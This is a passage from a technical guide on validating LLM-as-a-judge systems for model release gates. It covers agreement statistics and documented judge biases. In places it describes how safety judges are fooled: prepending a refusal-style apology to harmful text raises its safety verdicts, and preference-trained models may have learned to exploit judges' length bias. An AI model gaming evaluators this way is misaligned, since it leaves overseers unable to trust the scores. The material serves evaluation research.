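The numerical scale matters too. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six judge models score 150 items on three scales. The table shows the intraclass correlation between the students' average score and the models' average. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and falls if one group consistently scores higher than the other.

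| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six test sets | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| MT-Bench chat answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, but the task mattered far more than the scale, and each single-task row is based on only 25 items. A team has more reason to use the same scale throughout than to look for the perfect one. The same judge was fairly inconsistent when it graded the same MT-Bench answers on different scales.

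### Where the 80% figure comes from

MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn conversations, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, choose between pairs of them. They then compared these choices with GPT-4's. The figures below are for the first turn:

| | Ties left out | Ties included |
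|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 66% |
| Two people | 81% | 63% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 33% |

The claim that judge models agree with people over 80% of the time comes from the first column. That column leaves out more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people, including those where GPT-4's verdict changed when the order of the answers changed.

Agreement also rose with the difference in quality between the models being compared, from 70% for similar models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, with ties excluded. A release gate usually compares a model with a slightly altered copy of itself, so agreement is likely to be closer to 70%.

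### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge and a person give the same label. It can be high even when the judge is useless. If people label 95% of the support assistant's answers safe, a judge that passes every answer agrees with them 95% of the time but catches none of the dangerous ones.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

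κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Multiplying the two raters' rates of using each label and adding the products gives p_e. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement equal to chance. By a common convention, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial".

Youden's J treats people's labels as the truth:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

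Sensitivity is the share of good answers the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers it fails. Unlike kappa, J doesn't change with the proportion of bad answers in the test, as long as the judge's two rates stay the same:

| Judge | Bad answers in the test | Raw agreement | Kappa | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 5% | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Passes 90% of good answers, fails 80% of bad ones | 5% | 89.5% | 0.39 | 0.70 |
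| The same judge | 50% | 85% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The more useful judge has lower raw agreement with people. Its kappa nearly doubles when half the answers are bad, even though the judge is the same, so a kappa means little unless the reader also knows what share of the answers were labeled good or bad.

On a graded scale, ordinary kappa treats all disagreements equally, however close the scores are. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for close scores. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), judges scored a set of scientific laws, with one aspect graded on several levels. For that aspect, the paper uses quadratic weights, which penalise a disagreement by the square of the distance between the scores, because exact matching understated the agreement.

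Krippendorff's alpha can handle several raters, missing ratings and graded scales:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the ratings were shuffled at random among the items. For yes/no labels, a disagreement counts as 1. For numerical scores, it often counts as the squared difference, so a 0 against a 4 counts 16 times as much as a 3 against a 4.

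A judge can give nearly the same average score as people while often disagreeing with them on individual answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy, people gave its answers an average of 1.632 out of 2 for sticking to the source text. The judge's average was 1.667, but agreement on individual answers was only 0.40 by weighted kappa. A judge's errors may cancel out in the average for one model but not for another.

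Correlation has a similar weakness, because a judge can put the answers in the right order and still score them all too low. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with a correlation of 0.95 and a kappa of 0.45. The study compared 54 judges with three expert annotators on 1,994 answers, using reference answers. Of the 36 judges that reached a correlation of 0.80, only 27 also agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

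Test–retest reliability measures whether the judge agrees with itself. The simplest version is the share of items that get the same verdict in two runs:

R = (1/N) Σ 1[verdict on item i in run 1 = verdict on item i in run 2]

Researchers can run a judge several times and calculate Krippendorff's alpha, treating each run as a separate rater. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured inconsistency between runs across several language tasks. Studies of this type have found that judges give the same verdict more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0, but as little as 70% of the time at 1. Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong, as with the judge that passes everything.

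### Why agreement between people sets a limit

If two people often disagree about answers, no judge can match both of them. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* therefore treats agreement between people as the practical ceiling for a judge. The judge in *BLUEX v2* fell below this ceiling, with kappas of 0.69 and 0.64 against the two people, compared with 0.82 between them. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), where people and a judge looked for undesirable behaviour in models' answers, the judge came close to the ceiling, with agreement of 0.71 with people, compared with 0.76 between people.

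Agreement between people is only an approximate ceiling on a judge's agreement with them. Suppose three people each label 80% of yes/no items correctly and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them agree on 68% of items, while a perfect judge agrees with each of them on 80%. Their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. A judge that is also right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, matches the majority on 74% of items. Comparing that 74% with the 68% agreement between people would wrongly suggest that the judge is more accurate than each person.

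He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, correct for this with a matched baseline, which measures how well each person agrees with the median rating of the others. On three software tasks, the best judges from earlier research scored below this baseline overall. Using Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve the results.

Part of judge models' apparent advantage over people on the items people dispute most comes from how researchers pick those items. Selecting items because the raters disagree guarantees low agreement among those raters, but it doesn't guarantee low agreement between them and an outsider. When He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place on disputed summaries of code, the person appeared to have the same advantage. The problem affects many items. In one task, the six raters' scores differed by at least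 two points on a scale from 0 to 4 for nearly half of the 400 commit messages (notes that explain a change to a program).

Weak agreement on single answers matters less if the errors average out. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared people's ratings of traits such as guardedness and deference with those of judge models. The correlations on single answers ranged from 0.14 to 0.60, and averaging the ratings for each model raised them substantially. A release gate also uses averages, but averaging doesn't remove a bias that affects every answer from one model.

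### When more than one rating is reasonable

Some disagreement happens because the question has no single right answer. Zheng and colleagues asked people who had disagreed with GPT-4's verdicts to read its reasons. They called the verdict reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. For example, a curt but accurate reply to an angry customer might reasonably count as rude or not rude, depending on what the rubric means by "rude".

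Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that making raters choose only one label hides this. Suppose everyone, including the judge, thinks both labels are reasonable for the curt reply. If people tend to choose "not rude" when forced and the judge tends to choose "rude", they seem to disagree even though they see the reply the same way. Two raters with different views can also happen to choose the same label.

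The team instead lets raters mark every label they find reasonable. For example, 50% might accept "rude" and 80% "not rude", which adds up to more than 100% because some accept both. For each label, the team compares the share of raters who accept it with the share of the judge's runs that accept it, then averages the squared differences.

Guerdan and colleagues tested eight judges on 11 rating tasks. On a task about toxic comments, the usual single-label method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small second from last. The alternative method ranked Mistral Small first, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. The conference version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers nine judges and reports a largest loss of 31%.

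The human data contained only single labels, so the researchers had to assume how often a person who chose one label would also have accepted the other. They repeated the analysis with different rates. The experiment shows that the single-label method can pick a poor judge, but the 30% figure depends partly on the assumed rate. At rates below roughly 20% to 30%, the KL divergence between the distributions of people's and the judge's single labels did almost as well as the new method.

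The easiest remedy is to improve the question raters are asked. Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "maybe" option, or a tie in pairwise scoring, with clear instructions on when to use it. A team that already has single labels can ask people to mark all reasonable labels on a small extra sample. In the experiments, 100 items were enough to recover most of the benefit.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

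None of these measures says how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this into a yes/no decision by asking whether the judge represents a group of people about as well as one of its members does. The test needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one person. On each item, measure how closely the judge matches the remaining people, and how closely the person left out does.
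2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge is at least as close (ρ_judge), and the share on which the person is at least as close (ρ_person). A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether ρ_judge > ρ_person − ε, where ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost.
4. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests.
5. Accept the judge if it passes against at least half of the people.

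This is another non-inferiority test, with ε as the margin. Suppose that on 100 items the judge is at least as close on 80, the person is at least as close on 85, and ε is 0.15. The judge's rate is 5 points lower, with a standard error of about 5.9, so the upper 95% bound on the difference is just under the 15-point margin. The judge would pass a single test against this person, but fail after the correction for testing three people.

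Calderon and colleagues tried six judges on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one judge passed the test with at least one prompt. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the test that doesn't need the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha falls too far. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If people have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so the data must show that alpha for the mixed group stays above 0.56.

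Across 18 judges and 20 datasets, 71 of 201 combinations passed (35%). With the best of several prompts for each combination, 95 passed (47%), but choosing the prompt after seeing the results makes the pass rate look higher than it would be on fresh data. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when agreement between people is below 0.2, because there is too little agreement for a judge to preserve. A judge that passes may still be more lenient towards the fine-tuned model than towards the base model, since neither test checks for this.

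### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran a much larger comparison in March and April 2026. They tested 21 judges from nine providers in 118 runs, which produced about 541,000 judgements. Besides 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, they used two other benchmarks. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers labelled for objective correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The table shows seven of the judges:

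| Judge | MT-Bench: raw agreement | MT-Bench: kappa | JudgeBench: kappa | RewardBench: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.834 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.817 |
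| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 |

On MT-Bench, agreement is about 85%, but kappa is only about 0.48. Chance agreement can't explain this gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute it to chance and call it kappa deflation. With 85% raw agreement, kappa would be 0.78 if chance agreement were one third, as they suggest, and 0.70 if it were one half. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of about 71%, which is incompatible with labels they describe as balanced.

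Ties are the likely explanation. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie. The paper doesn't explicitly say that kappa includes them, but it discusses kappa in terms of three labels (A, B and tie). Including ties would also fit the original MT-Bench results, where GPT-4 and people agreed 66% of the time with ties counted. If chance agreement is one third, that gives a kappa of 0.49. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the reported kappa values are close to what chance correction predicts from raw agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the labels 94.3% of the time, which should give a kappa of about 0.89, and the paper reports 0.879.

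The gap on MT-Bench is therefore probably due more to how judges handle ties than to lucky guesses. This matters for a release gate because a light fine-tune may leave many answers about as good as the original model's, and a judge that picks a winner anyway adds noise or bias to the comparison.

The judges' rankings also changed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. The paper gives the largest shift as 14 places in some passages and 15 in others, but its table of ranks supports 15. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three benchmarks (MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench). The paper also lists Claude Opus 4.6 as doing so, but its table ranks that model fourth on RewardBench.

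The 21 kappas on MT-Bench all lie between 0.376 and 0.511, too close together for the rankings to mean much. On JudgeBench they range from 0.271 to 0.875, and Mixtral 8x22B came last. Yet in Han and colleagues' study, where every judge had a reference answer, Mixtral had the highest kappa of the judges that passed both tests. Mixtral had also written some of the answers in that study, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that a judge may be good at checking an answer against a reference answer and poor at working out which answer is right.

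Norman and colleagues also tested repeatability and the effect of answer order. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had nearly perfect test–retest reliability on MT-Bench, at 0.992 and 0.988. But swapping the order of the two answers changed Qwen's verdict in 18.9% of cases and Gemini's in 12.2%. On JudgeBench, the swap changed Qwen's verdict in 36.7% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6's in 2.2%.

The paper defines position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts for the answer in position A. It reports 0.192 for Qwen and 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 0.002 for the least biased judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two high figures are inconsistent with the swap results. If a judge prefers the same answer after a swap, each position gets one win, so only changed verdicts can create bias. A judge that changes 18.9% of its verdicts can therefore have a bias of at most about 0.095.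 The published figures may count ties or use a different formula. The swap results alone still show that a highly repeatable judge can depend heavily on answer order.

The judges seemed to have a negligible preference for longer answers. The correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, but Norman and colleagues used only one rubric and caution against assuming the same for other rubrics.

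They recommend five checks before a team uses a judge:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha beside raw agreement, and treat it as the main figure.
2. Run every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Measure test–retest reliability over at least three runs at a temperature of 0, with stored responses switched off.
4. Test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
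5. If test–retest reliability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The first check should also require calculating both figures on the same items and stating whether they include ties. The 0.10 limit in the last check is also doubtful. Going by the swap results, neither Qwen nor Gemini 2.5 Flash could exceed it on MT-Bench under the paper's definition, so both would pass a check that is meant to catch them.

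Norman and colleagues switched off or limited reasoning in the models that normally reason before answering, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This kept the judges comparable and stopped long reasoning from cutting off verdicts, but these models might do better or worse without these limits.

*Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) used four newer judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, to check reports on humanitarian emergencies. The project plan required agreement of at least 0.7 but didn't specify a measure. All four judges reached 0.7 on raw agreement, but only Gemini reached it on kappa. Luna's kappa was 0.76 on reports by professionals and 0.47 on machine-written ones. There were only 50 items of each kind, and a different mix of labels could account for some of the difference. Still, the judge in a release gate grades only machine-written answers, so a team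 should measure the judge's agreement with people on those.

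## Known biases of judge models

A judge model can agree with people on most answers and still score some answers higher for reasons unrelated to quality, such as their length or their position in the prompt. These biases matter for a release gate because fine-tuning changes many of the same features. If training makes a support assistant wordier and the judge gives longer answers higher scores, the assistant's score rises even if customers get no better help.

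### Position

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the judge's prompt. Evaluators can detect it by having the judge compare the same two answers twice, with their order swapped the second time. They don't need to know which answer is better, because if the judge picks whichever answer comes first both times, its verdicts are inconsistent.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judge models compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles. When the judges had to name a winner, swapping the order of the summaries changed the verdict on between 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs. The favoured position depended on the layout of the prompt. With the article above the summaries, DeepSeek chose whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and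 whichever came second on 1%. With the article below, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Judges Matters* that four open-weight judges from 2024 did even worse, reversing 55.4% of their verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped. A judge that chose at random would reverse half its verdicts on average, so a higher rate means that order influenced the verdicts.

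Some newer judges have little position bias, but others have a lot. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict changed with the order of the summaries on 908 pairs, and on 794 of them it chose whichever came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such pairs and favored one position much less strongly.

Tests that give a judge two identical answers can miss position bias, because the judge can easily call a tie. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested safety judges on both identical and different answers. GPT-4o showed no position bias on identical answers, but position shifted its win rates by 15 points when the answers came from different models. Norman and colleagues, who swapped real pairs, also found large effects in some judges. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) calls position bias negligible, with scores of at most 0.04 for five judges on a scale where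 1 is total bias, but those tests used identical answers.

Counting a win only if the judge picks the same answer in both orders removes the advantage an answer gains from its position, but also discards any real preference the judge had on the other pairs. Letting judges answer "equal" on its own made their verdicts differ between the two orders more often in six of Zarei and colleagues' eight settings, because judges switched between naming a winner and calling a tie.

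In one study, the judge wrote an analysis of each summary, then compared the two on one criterion at a time, with the option to call them equal. This cut disagreements between verdicts given in the two presentation orders by 44% to 65%. But the judge named the same winner in both orders only 9% to 29% of the time, and mostly called the summaries equal, so a release gate that used this method might miss a small regression. The study had no human labels, so it is unclear whether the more consistent verdicts were more accurate.

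Pointwise scoring doesn't entirely avoid order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order in which a rubric lists its scores affected the grades given by six judges. Evaluators can correct for this by repeating the grading with the scores in different orders, so that each score appears equally often in each position.

A light fine-tune can produce many near-ties, and Zarei and colleagues suspect that judges rely on position when two answers are hard to tell apart. Fine-tuning may therefore increase the effect of position bias, although it doesn't cause the bias. The results are most distorted if the team always shows the models in the same order. Suppose two models are equally good and position alone decides 30% of verdicts. A fine-tuned model that always gets the favoured place wins that 30% plus half of the remaining 70%, a win rate of 65%.

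### Length

Length bias is a preference for longer answers, or occasionally shorter ones, regardless of their quality. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, but Soumik found a strong preference for longer answers in three of the same models.

Soumik tested judges for length bias by expanding 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length, intending the two versions to be equally good. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the longer version minus the share on which it chose the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter version slightly more often, at −0.12. Zarei and colleagues also found a length effect in ordinary summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons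 that had a winner.

A correlation between answer length and a judge's verdicts isn't enough to show bias, because a perfect judge will also choose longer answers more often if they really are better. A biased judge can also produce no correlation. Suppose the longer answer is better in 100 of 300 pairs, and the shorter answer is better in the other 200. The judge gets 90% of the first group right but only 70% of the second, because length sometimes misleads it. It therefore picks the longer answer 90 + 60 = 150 times, which is exactly half, so its verdicts show no correlation with length.

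If a team knows which answers are right, it can measure a judge's bias toward longer answers as the judge's accuracy when the longer answer is right minus its accuracy when the shorter one is right. For example, a judge that is 90% accurate in the first case and 70% accurate in the second has a bias of 20 points. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses this measure for judges of answers about images.

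Editing answers is another way to separate length from content, but it is hard to lengthen an answer without changing what it claims. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to pad sentences harmlessly, but their three annotators disagreed so often about whether the meaning had changed that the researchers dropped those edits. Some of the preference Soumik measured may therefore have been a reaction to new content. But when Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant rephrased safety answers at greater length, their judges' win rates changed by less than 2.5 points.

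Length bias persists, but it varies with the judge and the task, so a team can't assume that its own judge is free of it.

One remedy for length bias is to make the answers about the same length. Zarei and colleagues counted the words in each summary and had the model rewrite it until it was within 10% of a target length. The longer summary then won 57% of decided comparisons instead of 74%. But rewriting can change the content, and customers won't see the rewritten answers, so a release gate can use this only as a supplementary check.

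#### Length-controlled win rates

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, correct for length after the judge has given its verdicts. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed reference model. The correction is a logistic regression, which predicts the probability that the tested model wins:

P(win) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x]

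The first term is the general difference between the tested model m and the reference model b. In the second term, ΔL is the difference in length between their answers, s is the typical size of that difference, and φ measures how much length affects the verdict. The tanh function flattens out, so an extra 1,000 words count for little more than an extra 500. The third term accounts for differences in difficulty between instructions.

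After fitting the regression, the researchers set ΔL to zero, which removes the second term, and average the predicted probabilities. This estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were the same length. Suppose the first and third terms are zero, φ is 0.8 and the tanh term is 0.5. The log-odds of winning are then 0.4, a win rate of about 60%. With ΔL at zero, the win rate is 50%, so the model's whole lead came from length.

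Dubois and colleagues tested the correction for answer length by asking GPT-4 Turbo for concise or detailed answers and comparing them with its normal ones. The raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, and the corrected one from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the correlation with the model ranking from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

The corrected win rate is still somewhat sensitive to length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's corrected win rate from 23% to 29% by changing only the length it asked for. The regression also doesn't distinguish useful detail from padding, so if a longer reply wins because it tells the customer how to reclaim a lost refund, the correction may lower the model's score unfairly. If the fine-tuned model's answers are nearly always longer, the data contain few equal-length pairs and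 the corrected figure is mostly extrapolation. It is safest to report the raw win rate, the corrected win rate and the average lengths together.

Supervised fine-tuning on detailed answers can trigger a judge's length bias, and so can preference-based fine-tuning if the people or models choosing between answers tend to pick the longer one. After the AlpacaEval ranking was corrected for length, the models that fell furthest were open models trained on preferences, which may have learned to exploit the judge. Training on short support replies could have the opposite effect and lower the judge's scores without any decline that customers would notice.

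### The judge's own answers and its family's

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favour its own answers. Counting how often a judge votes for itself doesn't measure this, because its answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a separate estimate of quality from the score a judge gives its own answers.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out another problem. A judge that got a question wrong probably finds it hard, so it may vote for its own wrong answer simply because it can't tell which answer is right. They measure the excess over what ordinary confusion would produce:

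excess = P(vote for its own bad answer) − P(vote for another model's equally bad answer)

On MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time, 23.3 points above the baseline expected from ordinary judging error. Gemma 2 27B did so 43.2% of the time, but that was only 0.9 points above its baseline. Over 37,448 comparisons, ordinary judging error accounted for all but 10.4% of the self-preference found by earlier methods. Some models, especially larger Qwen models, still showed a clear bias.

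Telling a judge model who wrote an answer can bias its score. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim et al., 2026) found no self-preference when judges didn't know who had made the selections they were scoring. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. A release gate should therefore remove model names from everything the judge reads.

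Judges can also favour models from their own family. Awuni and colleagues tested this with models from Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, and no judge scored its own answers. They compared the support each family's answers got from the judge in that family with the support they got from the other three judges. All four families got more support from their own judge, by between 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 points for Gemma. A simpler comparison, of how each judge treated its own family and the others, mostly measured answer quality. It made the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge look fair because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

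Judge models may favor text from their own model family partly because it is familiar. Per word, such text was about twice as predictable to the judges as text from other families, and controlling for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%.

In most release gates, the base model and the fine-tuned model belong to the same family, so a judge's preference for one model family should help both about equally. However, training on another family's answers can give the fine-tuned model an advantage by making its text more familiar to the judge.

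### Preference leakage

Preference leakage happens when a judge overrates a model because that model's training data came from a model related to the judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a small student model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students.

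Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives that student 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The preference leakage score averages this with the equivalent figure for Gemini and Gemini's student. The score can't show which of the two judges is wrong, only that each is kinder to its own student than the other judge is. These are the scores for Mistral 7B students, with GPT and Gemini models as judges:

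| How the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Leakage rose steadily with the share of synthetic data in the training set, and the researchers found no safe threshold. However, the leakage score between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero.

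The judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, but a small trained classifier identified which of the three judges had taught a student 82.4% of the time. The students had evidently acquired traits from their teachers. Rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting reduced it by almost as much.

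Judge models' bias toward text like their own is a risk mainly when a model is fine-tuned on another model's answers. Old conversations written by human agents don't carry this risk, but a company might have GPT tidy them up or invent extra ones, and then use a GPT model as the judge. This would raise the fine-tuned model's scores but not the base model's.

The easiest remedy is to record which models wrote or edited the training data and choose a judge from another family. That isn't always enough, because developers rarely disclose what their models were trained on, and two apparently unrelated models may have learned from the same model's output. If a team has to use a related judge, it can adjust the scores using a separate set of examples. In Li and colleagues' tests, this adjustment cut the gap between errors that favored models trained on the judge's output and errors that went against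 them from 17.8 to 7.3 points. Telling the judge to be fair did not help.

### Formatting and cited authority

Formatting had a much larger effect than position or length in Soumik's experiments. When judges compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, the bias towards markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B. Only GPT-4o was close to neutral, at +0.10.

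Two people who looked at 30 of the pairs chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time on the same pairs. Some preference for markdown would be reasonable, since it can make an answer easier to read. The sample is small, but the gap is too wide for readability alone to explain.

Judge models tend to give higher scores to answers with headings and bullet points. A model trained on other models' answers will often pick up this formatting and score higher as a result. A support assistant trained on plain emails may lose the formatting and seem to have got worse. The team can convert the answers of both models being compared to plain text before judging the content, and count the formatting separately. However, the plain-text comparison gives no credit for formatting that improves an answer, such as presenting the eight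 steps for resetting a password as a numbered list instead of one long paragraph.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added invented references to answers and had judge models compare the answers for safety. No judge significantly favoured the answers with references, and several marked them down, lowering their win rate by up to eight points. Fine-tuning an assistant to cite company policy could therefore make it look slightly less safe than it is.

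### Apologies and safety judges

Models often apologize when they refuse dangerous requests, so apologies tend to appear in safe answers. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested whether judges mistake apologies for safety. They added a sentence such as "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" to the start of an answer and left the harmful text after it unchanged. Eleven judges then compared each answer with its apologetic copy, and a fair judge would have called every pair a tie.

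| Judge | Net preference for the apologetic copy | Change in win rate between two models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

The last column comes from a more realistic test, in which the judges compared answers from two different models and only one model's answers had the apology. A shift of 15 points is still far larger than the margin of most release gates. Judges that agreed more with people weren't reliably less affected by the apology, because in most human-labelled data the apologetic answers are the safe ones.

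Customer support conversations contain many apologies, so a model fine-tuned on them might begin every reply with one, including a reply that helps a caller get into somebody else's account. An apology for a late parcel isn't worded as a refusal, so it may affect a judge's verdict less than the sentence in the experiment did. Newer judges may also be less susceptible to this bias. The team can test for it by adding its assistant's most common opening to some harmful answers and checking whether the verdicts change.

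Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking narrower questions, such as whether an answer contains misinformation, instead of which answer is safer. For the support assistant, the team could ask the judge whether the reply reveals any account details. A narrow question covers only the harms the team thought of, so the gate needs several such questions.

### Confident tone, and tests that edit one property

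A judge model should detect when an answer becomes more confident than the facts allow. Chen, Chen and colleagues tested this by changing one property of a sentence at a time and checking whether the verdict changed only when it should. Some edits made a claim stronger or broader than its evidence supported, while others changed only the wording or layout.

Three annotators compared 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which version was the edited one, and the researchers kept only the edits that the annotators judged to have the intended effect. Seven judge models then graded the sentences. The researchers turned the grades into verdicts with a cut-off for each judge, chosen so that at least 90% of its verdicts stayed the same after a harmless edit.

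The examples below adapt the edits to customer support. The percentages are the seven judges' average on the original sentences.

| Edit | Example | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen a quantity | "Most orders" becomes "all orders" | Yes | 44.5% |
| Remove a condition | "Returns are free within 30 days" becomes "Returns are free" | Yes | 37.9% |
| Add emphasis | "This fixes the fault" becomes "This completely fixes the fault" | Yes | 23.5% |
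| Remove a hedge | "Should arrive by Friday" becomes "will arrive by Friday" | Yes | 21.0% |
| Reorder the clauses | "If it's late, call us" becomes "Call us if it's late" | No | 8.4% |
| Change the register | "Get in touch" becomes "Please contact us" | No | 5.3% |
| Change the format | A sentence becomes a bullet point | No | 2.9% |

Overall, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56.1% of the edits that mattered. A team needs both numbers because a judge that passes everything would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

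Ordinary agreement figures can hide a judge model's reliance on surface features. A simple predictor that saw only features such as length and punctuation reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, so a judge could match many human labels without understanding the answers.

Training for an upbeat, decisive tone is the obvious trigger, because it removes hedges. The judge may detect the friendlier tone but not that the assistant now promises a delivery date nobody can guarantee. A rubric item on unconfirmed promises, like the one suggested for Good Vibes Corp, may help. The team can test this by running edits like those in the table on its own judge and prompts, though such tests only cover the properties somebody thought to edit.

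### Leniency

Judge models can be too lenient, passing bad answers as good. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured this by having 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then having the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. They recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback (sensitivity) but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback (specificity).

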